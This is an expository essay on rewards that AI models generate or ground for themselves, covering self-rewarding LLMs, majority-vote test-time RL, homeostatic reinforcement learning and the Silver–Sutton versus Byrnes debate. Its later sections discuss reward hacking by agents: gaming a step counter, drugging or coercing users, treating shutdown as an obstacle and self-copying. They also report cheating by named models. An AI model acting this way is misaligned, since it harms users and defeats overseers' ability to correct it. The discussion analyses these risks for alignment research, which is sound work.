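Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, mark its own answers out of five. A written prompt told it to add a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. They first trained it on 3,200 answers that people had written and on 1,630 examples of marking that agreed with human rankings. Then they repeated a loop:

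1. A separate, fixed model wrote new questions.
2. The model in training gave four answers to each question and marked every answer three times.
3. A program paired the answer with the highest average mark with the one with the lowest.
4. The model trained to make the better answer in each pair more likely, and the trained model did the answering and marking in the next round.

GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before the loop and 20.4% of the time after two rounds. The model also became slightly better at judging answers. When people had ranked one answer above another, it agreed with them 78.7% of the time before the loop and 81.7% after it. The reward therefore changed during training and moved a little closer to human judgement, although nothing in the loop was designed to do this.

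Most of the skill at marking still came from people. Without the marking examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time, so those examples added almost 14 percentage points and the loop added three. With a different marking prompt and no examples, agreement was only 26.6%. The loop did little for mathematics or logic, and Yuan and colleagues infer that it mainly helps a model use what it already knows. The average answer also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve the mathematics by having the model judge each step of its reasoning.

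### Rewarding the most common answer

Mathematics allows a simpler reward, because a program can easily see whether two final answers are the same. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, had a model write 64 answers to each question. A program treated the most common final answer as correct. Each of the 32 answers it kept for training earned 1 if it matched the winner and 0 if it didn't. After each update the model answered and voted again. It practised on the test questions themselves, but never saw the correct answers. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

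| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 48.6 | 63.7 |

It seems odd that a model could learn anything from its own votes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward does to a single question. Let p be the share of the model's answers that match the winner. If the model trained on that vote until it had nothing more to gain, the new share would be

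p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. A real update moves the model only part of the way to p′.

Suppose e^(1/β) is 2, so that each round doubles the odds of the winning answer. On question A, the model is right 60% of the time. On question B, it is right 30% of the time, gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers in the remaining 20%. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote on A and the wrong one wins on B. On A, the first round gives 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4), or 75%. On B, the popular wrong answer rises to 67%, and the other answers shrink in proportion:

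| Round | A: right answer (wins) | B: popular wrong answer (wins) | B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 7% |
| 4 | 96% | 94% | 4% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.95 and average accuracy rises from 45% to almost 50%, even though the model has nearly lost the ability to answer B. It could have scored 50% at the start by submitting the answer that won each vote.

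The votes alone don't show which question is which, because on both of them one answer leads and then extends its lead. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in such votes into chance error from a small sample and bias in what the model most often answers. More samples reduce the chance error, but on B they only make the wrong answer more certain to win. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

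He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the majority vote and every update raises its share, the model ends up giving only that answer. In the example, which treats questions separately, accuracy could never pass 50%. Zuo and colleagues, however, found that after training, a smaller Qwen model's average score on a set of competition problems was more than 20 points above what its majority votes had scored at the start. Practice on some questions must therefore have improved the model's answers to others, changing some of the votes.

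Zuo and colleagues also argue that a wrong vote does less harm than one would expect. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the winning answer and correctly received 0. But the 92% figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose a wrong answer wins with 16% of the samples, the right answer has 4%, and the other 80% are scattered wrong answers. Then 80% of the rewards are correct, even though the only rewarded answer is wrong.

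### Rewarding confidence

A model can also earn reward for being sure of itself. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty:

reward = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's forecast for the next token, and U is a forecast that gives every token the same probability. If a vocabulary had only four tokens, a forecast of 25% for each would score 0. A forecast of 70% for one token and 10% for each of the others would score 0.43, and a forecast of 97% and 1% each would score 2.08. The model writes seven solutions to a problem, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with this reward and with two others:

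| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Matching the known answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward gave slightly worse results at mathematics than training with known answers, but much better results at programming, which the model hadn't practised. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Part of this gain came from learning to respond properly, because before training the model mostly produced repetitive nonsense when it received questions in a chat format.

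*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding, also defines the reward as a form of confidence, the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. The guarantees therefore don't obviously extend to a model that scores answers with a written marking scheme, as Yuan and colleagues' model did.

The outcome depends on which copy of the model measures the confidence. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original, the model learned within about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model did the scoring. *Co-rewarding* (2025) nevertheless attributes collapse to rewards that come from the current model's view of a single version of the question. It recommends comparing different views and separating the reward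 from the model in training. But the frozen copy was already entirely separate, so separation alone can't be enough to prevent collapse.

### What happens in longer training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that rewarding agreement among a model's answers at first worked about as well as training on known answers. Later the model learned to be consistent instead of correct, which risked a collapse in performance. A study by He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on about 17,000 problems. The reward from voting kept rising after accuracy on three mathematics tests began to fall. Even with the most stable settings they found after thorough tuning, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

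They also compared five self-rewards, which failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 0.9 per token, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low entropy, averaged over the answer, and led the model to repeat predictable text. Performance declined most slowly with voting and self-certainty, which may be why Zhao, Kang and colleagues saw no exploitation of their updated scorer.

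Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems never caused a collapse, while training on 512 or more consistently did. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise the answers it gives most often to a few problems without changing much else. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also attributes collapse to interactions among many problems, and derives a threshold for the number needed to cause it. These results suggest that self-reward is safest for brief training on a small set of problems and is a poor basis for unlimited training.

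Developers would therefore like to know when to stop training a model on its own rewards. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the winning answer to each problem is and how often the winner changes. A measure from He and colleagues counts the steps before a model's rewards almost never match the true ones. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on known answers. By their definition, the measure compares the model's rewards with the true ones, so it requires known answers, although they say it doesn't.

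### Gains from meaningless rewards

He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. Rewarding the model for matching those answers still improved its scores on two other tests. It is hard to attribute this improvement to what the model learned from the answers, so perhaps the reward doesn't need to carry any information.

In 2025, Shao and others trained language models with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of their work and the replies to it, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

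There are three competing explanations:

- **Memory.** The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.
- **Clipping.** Training methods cap how far one update can change the model. This cap may strengthen habits that the model already has, such as working through a problem in code.
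- **Strength.** Some researchers reply that the effect of clipping is too small, and that strong models outside the Qwen family also gain.

*Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Prompts can matter a lot. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changing the prompt format can substantially shift the starting score of Qwen's mathematical models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

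These results weaken the most striking evidence for learning from votes, because Zuo and colleagues got their largest gains with the same Qwen model and partly on the same test. The two groups' methods differ, so one can't simply subtract 21.4 from Zuo's 36.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B's 15-point gain is better evidence that votes can help, because random rewards did little for Llama models.

### Tasks that a program can check

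The rewards so far depend on the model's own answers or forecasts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, add a check that doesn't. Their model sets itself programming puzzles, and Python runs the code to find out what the right answer is. The model plays two roles:

1. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails, gives two different results or uses certain risky packages.
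2. As solver, the model sees part of the puzzle and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
3. The solver earns 1 if Python confirms the answer. A wrong answer in the right format costs 0.5, and an answer in the wrong format costs 1.
4. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success over several attempts. If the solver always or never succeeds, the proposer earns 0. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the success rate.
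5. The same model then trains on both kinds of reward.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that the solver gets right half the time. The formula gives the highest rewards to puzzles that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The only puzzle that people supplied was a trivial program that returns its input, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues say that the model could have started without it. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. Its overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its size in the comparison, although the earlier models had trained on thousands of problems that people had selected. Llama 3.1 8B gained only about three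 points in each subject. The starting model limits the quality of both the proposed puzzles and the solutions, and the models used here had already learned a great deal from human code.

In the worked example, suppose a program could check the answers to question B, which the model got right 30% of the time. The program would give the right answer a reward of 1 and the popular wrong answer 0. If each round doubled the right answer's odds, its share would rise to 46%, 63%, 77% and 87% over four rounds, instead of falling to 4%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to voting and shows a tool correcting a popular wrong answer. The model still has to produce the right answer some of the time, because a check can't reward an answer the model never gives.

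He et al. tried an intermediate approach, in which a model combined given numbers to reach a target and then judged whether it had succeeded. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, and this reward worked far better than rewarding low entropy. The accuracy of the rewards dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, and then recovered to more than 50%. He et al. class this reward as external, although the model itself did the checking. The untrained base version worked with only one of two checking prompts, a problem that checking the sums in Python would have avoided.

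A real check, such as running code in Python, can confirm that an output is right, but not that the puzzle was worth setting or that the reasoning was harmless. Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that their Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which they call the "uh-oh moment". *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that when one system both generates and verifies, the two roles can come to share the same mistakes while the reward keeps rising. It recommends keeping some evidence that doesn't depend on the training loop.

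### Motif: a language model's preferences as another agent's reward

A language model can also supply the reward for an agent that isn't a language model. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this for NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The game often describes events in short messages. Llama 2 70B read pairs of these messages and chose the better event in each pair, or neither. A smaller network then learned a score for each message, using the same kind of formula that turns human comparisons into rewards.

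The game-playing agent learned from this reward:

reward = r / Nᵝ if r is above a threshold, and otherwise 0

N counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and β here sets how quickly repetition reduces the reward. If a message scores 2 and β is 1, the agent earns 2 the first time, 1 the second time and 0.67 the third. This discourages the agent from repeating one high-scoring event.

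Motif's agent, which trained only on Llama's preferences, got a higher game score than an agent that trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed to deeper levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while Motif's agent stayed alive longer and killed more monsters. Llama's general knowledge evidently made its preferences a better training signal than the score, which rewards going deeper largely regardless of whether the player is ready. The score still contributed indirectly, because the game messages Llama compared came from games played by agents that had trained on it.

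In Motif, the game determines which events happen, and Llama judges which of them are good. The agent has to make the game display a message that Llama rates as good, so it can't earn a reward just by sounding confident or agreeing with itself. But the game can't correct Llama's preferences if they are mistaken.

One of the hardest tasks in NetHack is to find a character called the oracle. With Llama's reward and the task's own reward together, the agent earned the task reward in about 30% of attempts, where earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues also found that adding a well-aligned reward to a task's reward can produce an agent that is misaligned with the task, which they call "misalignment by composition".

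## What would ground a criterion that an agent builds?

When a language model supplies the reward, its mistakes may go uncorrected. A common response is that an agent can build any number of layers of learned motives, as long as the lowest layer depends on real consequences.

### Why the lowest layer matters

Temporal-difference learning shows why learned reinforcers cannot rest only on one another. Suppose a bell always follows a light, the light always follows the bell, and nothing else ever happens. The agent's forecast for each is then the discounted forecast for the other:

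V(light) = γV(bell) and V(bell) = γV(light)

With a discount of 0.9, only zero satisfies both equations, so any value the agent starts with will shrink to zero. Without discounting, the two values only have to be equal, so their size is arbitrary, and 500 would work as well as 5.

This shows that the hierarchy needs some reward at the bottom, but not that the reward has to be a real consequence. An engineer could give the agent 1 point for each ring of the bell, and its values would still converge. A grounded reward depends on measured consequences, not on someone's prior judgement of the action. The case for using one is that prior judgements can be wrong. A robot that is rewarded for mopping because its engineer thinks mops clean best will never discover that steam works better, but it could if its reward depended on how much dirt is left on the floor.

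The relevant consequences may be in the agent's body or in the world around it. A body has needs, such as food or battery charge, that the agent must meet to keep functioning. Consequences in the world can be measured, for example by exam results or the amount of dirt on a floor, and usually matter because somebody cares about them.

### Reward from the needs of a body

Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce their needs has a modern mathematical version. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set point. They call the distance from the set points the drive, D, and define reward as the fall in drive that an outcome causes:

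D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's present state, hᵢ is the level of one quantity in it, and h*ᵢ is that quantity's set point. K is what the outcome adds to each level, and the numbers n and m determine the shape of the drive. With one quantity, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point.

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 and a present level of 4, and each meal adds 3:

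| Meal | Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal goes from very rewarding to mildly rewarding to unpleasant, although the reward formula hasn't changed. An agent that received a fixed amount of reward for food would have no reason to stop eating.

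The formula also makes the hungry animal cautious. A certain meal of 3 units is worth 27, while a coin toss between a meal of 6 units and nothing is worth (36 + 0)/2 = 18, even though both provide 3 units on average.

One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another, if n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is still the squared distance, so the first meal gives a reward of 27 to an animal that is hungry but not thirsty. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the meal reduces the drive from √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or 50.9, to √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or 37.1, so the reward is only 13.8. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppressed another in this way. Hunger, for example, reduced sexual behaviour.

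### Why the agent has to discount

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future. Adding up the discounted rewards makes most of the terms combine:

total = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of its future drives. If the hungry animal eats 6 units immediately and then stays at 10, its total reward is 36. It could instead starve until its level reached 0, for a reward of −64, and then eat 10 units, for a reward of 100. With a discount of 0.9, the total would be −64 + 90 = 26. Without discounting, it would be 36, the same as for eating immediately. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy.

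Because the agent forecasts its rewards, it can also act before a need arises, which Hull's theory couldn't explain. In one experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol every day. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they received only the cue, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could warm itself at the cue, and it learned to do so because this kept its temperature closer to the set point later. The cue gained its value from a change in the body, as the light in the earlier example did from food.

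Homeostatic reward also gives an agent warnings before it dies. Keramati and Gutkin started a simulated agent 30 units from its set point with no knowledge of which actions helped. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set point, because each move in the wrong direction was punished. But the agent could move only one unit at a time, whereas a robot at the top of a staircase gets no such series of small punishments before it falls.

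### Taste as a stand-in for nourishment

Digestion is slow, yet food is rewarding as soon as an animal tastes it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how the food will affect the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. They point to an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, where they could taste it, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs, even though both quenched their thirst.

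Saccharin tastes like food but provides no energy, so an animal that likes it has overestimated how much the saccharin will reduce its need. Very tasty food may cause a different error, which Keramati and Gutkin represent by adding a constant T to the reward. If T is 12 in the earlier example, the third meal is worth −9 + 12 = 3 and a fourth would be worth −27 + 12 = −15. An animal that considers one meal at a time would therefore eat the third and stop at a level of 13. In their simulation, the agents with tasty food also settled above the set point.

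So the best-known grounded reward already relies on a proxy that evolution or learning provided, and manufacturers have learned to separate that proxy from nourishment. Later signals can partly correct the proxy. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. The agent may also have to estimate its own condition. *Homeostasis after injury* (2026) models pain and recovery in an agent that receives only noisy information about its internal state and has to infer how badly hurt it is.

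### What the experiments test

Several experiments support the idea that reward depends on need. They measure dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells release in response to rewards and to cues that predict them. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats have their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the one they had just consumed, and returned to its earlier pattern when the rats were hungry again.

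Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to recognise one tone that meant food and another that meant water. These were the peak responses of the dopamine cells, in standard deviations:

| State of the mice | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 7.58 | 4.62 |
| Thirsty | 4.41 | 8.40 |

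The researchers then used a drug to activate hunger-promoting cells in mice that had eaten as much as they wanted. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. The mice also went for food far more often, although they didn't need any. The reward system evidently responds to signals of hunger rather than directly to a shortage of energy.

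Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues reported in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation* (July 2026) that salt triggered dopamine release in rats that were short of sodium. In the rats that reached satiation, the response dropped sharply just before their behaviour changed. This fits the general theory, but the squared distance in the example would produce a steadier decline, so the real drive may have a different shape.

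A simpler rule that multiplies the size of the need by the size of the meal would also make food more rewarding to a hungry animal, so these results don't establish Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The two rules give different values for large portions. For an animal at level 7, meals of 3, 6 and 9 are worth 9, 0 and −27 under the squared-distance formula, but 9, 18 and 27 under the simpler rule. Keramati and Gutkin list the effect of large portions among the predictions that could test their theory.

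### Who sets the set points?

Keramati and Gutkin treat an animal's set points and the shape of its drive as products of evolution. Some biologists doubt that the body stores set points at all, and think a steady weight or temperature is just the level at which opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can describe such a balance mathematically as a set point. That seems right, but it means that nothing in the body need represent a set point as a target.

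In a robot, engineers choose the set points. Yoshida and colleagues write that homeostatic reward lets an agent learn to meet several needs without a reward system outside its body. Their examples include simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies to reach food, and a version that works on a physical robot. This is an advantage because nobody had to reward each movement. But putting the reward inside the body doesn't mean that the agent made it, and the same was true when Barto moved the critic inside the organism.

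*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a simulation study, answers that the set points aren't arbitrary, because an agent's viability depends on them. That is true of a robot's battery. Its engineers may choose a target charge of 80%, but they didn't decide that a robot with no charge stops working. The same formula would work equally well with a set point for the number of red objects in a room, which the robot could ignore forever without coming to harm. Yoshida and colleagues even mention a proposal that people set themselves financial goals that act as set points. So the formula grounds a reward only when it is applied to a quantity that the agent depends on.

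### Byrnes's account of the brain

Hunger and thirst cover only a small part of what people want. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a broader account of how innate rewards lead to learned wants. In his view, the brain runs a kind of actor-critic learning. Innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, issue primary rewards for things like eating when hungry, avoiding pain and feeling liked. The rest of the brain learns a model of the world and which concepts in that model to value.

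Credit assignment connects the two. Byrnes's first approximation is that whatever thought is active when a reward arrives gets the credit. If someone tastes a new kind of cake and enjoys it, her concept of that cake gains value, so the thought of buying one becomes attractive, and then perhaps the thought of earning the money for it. Before she had a concept of the cake, she couldn't want it, however much she would have enjoyed it. Reading about a pleasure has much less effect than experiencing it, which Byrnes uses to explain why people get addicted to cocaine by taking it but not by studying it.

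This rule leads to mistakes, such as belief in lucky underwear, and evolution seems to have restricted it. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't readily learn to link a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock.

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay that shares its title with Glukhov's, Byrnes (2021) argues that the circuits that calculate primary reward do little or no learning. If they learned to maximise their own output, they could just produce more reward. He also argues that one reward signal would not be enough. A young bird should get more reward for its song the better the song sounds, so that the bird learns to sing well, but more reward for practising the worse the song sounds, so that a bad singer keeps practising. Byrnes cites evidence that birds solve this by sending different signals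 to different parts of the brain.

Some innate rewards also depend on learned concepts. For example, Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that a person knows is behind her. If only the sight of the spider were punishing, she could learn to feel better by closing her eyes. Byrnes therefore proposes that a learned predictor connects her thoughts to the innate circuit, so that believing a spider is nearby can itself trigger the punishment.

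Experiments on hungry and thirsty animals are good evidence that signals from the body change how dopamine cells respond to learned cues. Mamaligas and colleagues also found that most of the cells responded to both food and water tones, which fits the idea of a common signal for different rewards. But they cite earlier work in which largely separate groups of cells responded after the animals swallowed food and after they swallowed water. They also don't know how the slow signal of hunger becomes a rapid change in the response to a tone.

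Byrnes's wider claims are more conjectural. He claims, for example, that a single framework covers pain, curiosity and morality, that the hypothalamus and brainstem do almost no learning, and that innate circuits can detect enough of a person's thoughts to reward kindness. He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define it differently, and that his ideas about social instincts need much more experimental work. The account is still useful here because it shows how a fairly small set of innate rewards could give a learner a great many motives that nobody specified.

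### Silver and Sutton's proposal

An artificial agent doesn't need a body like an animal's if it can measure what its actions do to the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from such measurements. Developers usually train language models on human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

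"Welcome to the Era of Experience" contrasts an expert who judges a cake recipe with someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty. Both give human feedback, but only the eater reports a consequence of using the recipe. The paper's grounded rewards therefore include people's reports of taste, pain or tiredness, along with profits, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

An agent that maximised a single one of these would be of little use to someone with a different goal. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that is itself a neural network:

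1. A user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter.
2. The network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, selects relevant signals and combines them into a single reward. For fitness, these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked.
3. The agent learns to maximise that reward.
4. The user says how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts how it selects and combines the signals.

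Suppose the network starts by adding the user's daily steps, in thousands, to her hours of sleep. After she complains of exhaustion, it triples the weight on sleep:

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs at dawn | 12 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Short runs after work | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The agent now recommends the short runs, although the user never told it how much sleep was worth. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and signals from the world at the lower level. It has the same structure as the search for an optimal reward that Singh and colleagues described, with the user's satisfaction as the outer criterion. The system would build its own reward function, but only from signals it can measure and under a standard a person supplies.

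A little human feedback could then direct a lot of learning. But Silver and Sutton only sketch the proposal and don't test it.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful agents will probably learn from experience, but argues that this plan would make them dangerous. One of his examples is an agent that attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter records 40,000 steps a day and the user sleeps for 8 hours, this scores 48 under the first reward above and 64 under the revised one, more than either honest plan. It scores higher than the short runs under any weighting that rewards steps, because it records more steps with the same amount of sleep.

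If the system based the reward on the user's sleep instead of her steps, the agent might drug her. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results might bribe the examiner. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent might force her to say she is satisfied. Byrnes calls the set of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit", because a better way of choosing among them doesn't help if they are all dangerous.

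This argument is convincing for simple combinations of signals, but Silver and Sutton's network could do more than reweight them. After the user complained about the shaker, it might learn not to count steps recorded while she is asleep. Byrnes expects the agent to find another loophole, and says that adding a second learning system changes the form of the gaming without ending it. He gives examples but no proof. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues also suggests this, but it doesn't cover rewards that people keep correcting, which is what Silver and Sutton propose.

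Byrnes's argument about correction is therefore more important. Developers already watch what an agent does, switch it off when it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. He accepts that this works now and will keep working for some time. But an agent that is good enough at planning will treat being switched off as an obstacle, and may behave well until nobody can stop it.

The agent's learned values add another difficulty, because an actor-critic agent chooses plans with its value function, and the reward corrects that function only after the agent has acted. If the value function assigns too high a value to a plan to copy the agent to another computer, the agent may already have copied itself by the time the reward corrects the error.

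Byrnes also explains why people may find Silver and Sutton's plan safer than it is. Most people have innate drives to care about others and follow norms, so they tend to expect the same of any intelligent agent. Language models pick up much of this behaviour from human writing. An agent that gets nearly all its motives from heart rates and exam results would have neither source, so it could learn exactly what hurts people without having any reason to avoid hurting them.

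Silver had already discussed the danger in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being would notice people's distress when it made too many paperclips and change what it was optimising, though he didn't claim to have the answers and said much research remained. Byrnes replies that an agent could also reduce signs of distress by coercing or altering the people who show them. So human feedback can correct the lower-level reward, but an agent that can control the people who give the feedback can corrupt it.

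### Replies in the discussion

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, citing cheating by two models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7. If so, developers would gain the tools for solving much of the alignment problem along with the capabilities.

Byrnes disagreed, because he expected ordinary correction to deal with such cases. Developers can penalise flagrant lying just as they reward correct answers, so he guessed that the companies would fix o3's dishonesty very soon without any new ideas. Another commenter expected that developers would patch the failures they test for, but that the patches would fail in more extreme cases.

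METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol counts against both Byrnes's guess and the first commenter's hope. More than a year later, ordinary correction hadn't removed even visible cheating, and the cheating hadn't stopped models from becoming much more capable. This makes it harder to assume that commercial pressure will solve the problem in time. It doesn't show that Byrnes is right about future agents that hide their intentions, since METR detected the cheating.

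Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning makes an agent think explicitly about reward, and suggested it might instead leave the agent with many separate likes and dislikes, as people seem to have. Byrnes answered that this wouldn't affect his argument, because an agent could be callous either because it was calculating how to get reward or because callousness had been rewarded in the past and now seemed natural to it.

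### A field of reward function design

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because humans can achieve great things and many are also kind. He infers that some reward functions can produce both achievement and kindness, and calls for a field of research to find them. He complains that reinforcement learning textbooks contain a lot about how to maximise a reward but very little about what the reward should be.

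In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mainly suggests looking beyond what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Suppose developers punish an agent whenever they catch it lying. This is equivalent to punishing it for getting caught, so the agent may learn to lie more carefully. A non-behaviourist reward would also depend on what the agent was thinking. Curiosity is a simple example, since it depends on what the agent expected. Byrnes believes human pride and sympathy work in a similar way, because people can feel ashamed of something nobody else will ever discover.

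This suggestion conflicts with the usual case for grounding. Silver and Sutton want reward to depend on measured consequences, and most such rewards are behaviourist by Byrnes's definition. His point is good because a consequence that nobody measures can't affect a reward that depends only on measurements. But a reading of the agent's thoughts is also a measurement. If developers train the agent against an imperfect reading, it may learn to think in ways that the reading misses.

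Byrnes also considers limiting how closely the agent's values come to match its reward. If they match too well, the agent will exploit every error in the reward. If learning stops too early, the agent may enter unfamiliar situations with half-formed values. He says he has no neat solution.

### Does grounding prevent gaming?

Grounding prevents some kinds of gaming. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can raise its score by repeating a common mistake, but repeating it won't help when the reward depends on whether a program runs. Similarly, a plausible recipe can win an expert's approval, but an agent rewarded for the cake itself has to make one that people will eat and say they like.

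The reward still depends on a measurement, and measurements can be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no sugar, a paint shaker makes a step counter record steps that nobody took, and a drug that activates hunger cells makes a well-fed mouse respond to food cues as if it were hungry. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable rewards applies to these signals as much as to hand-written rewards.

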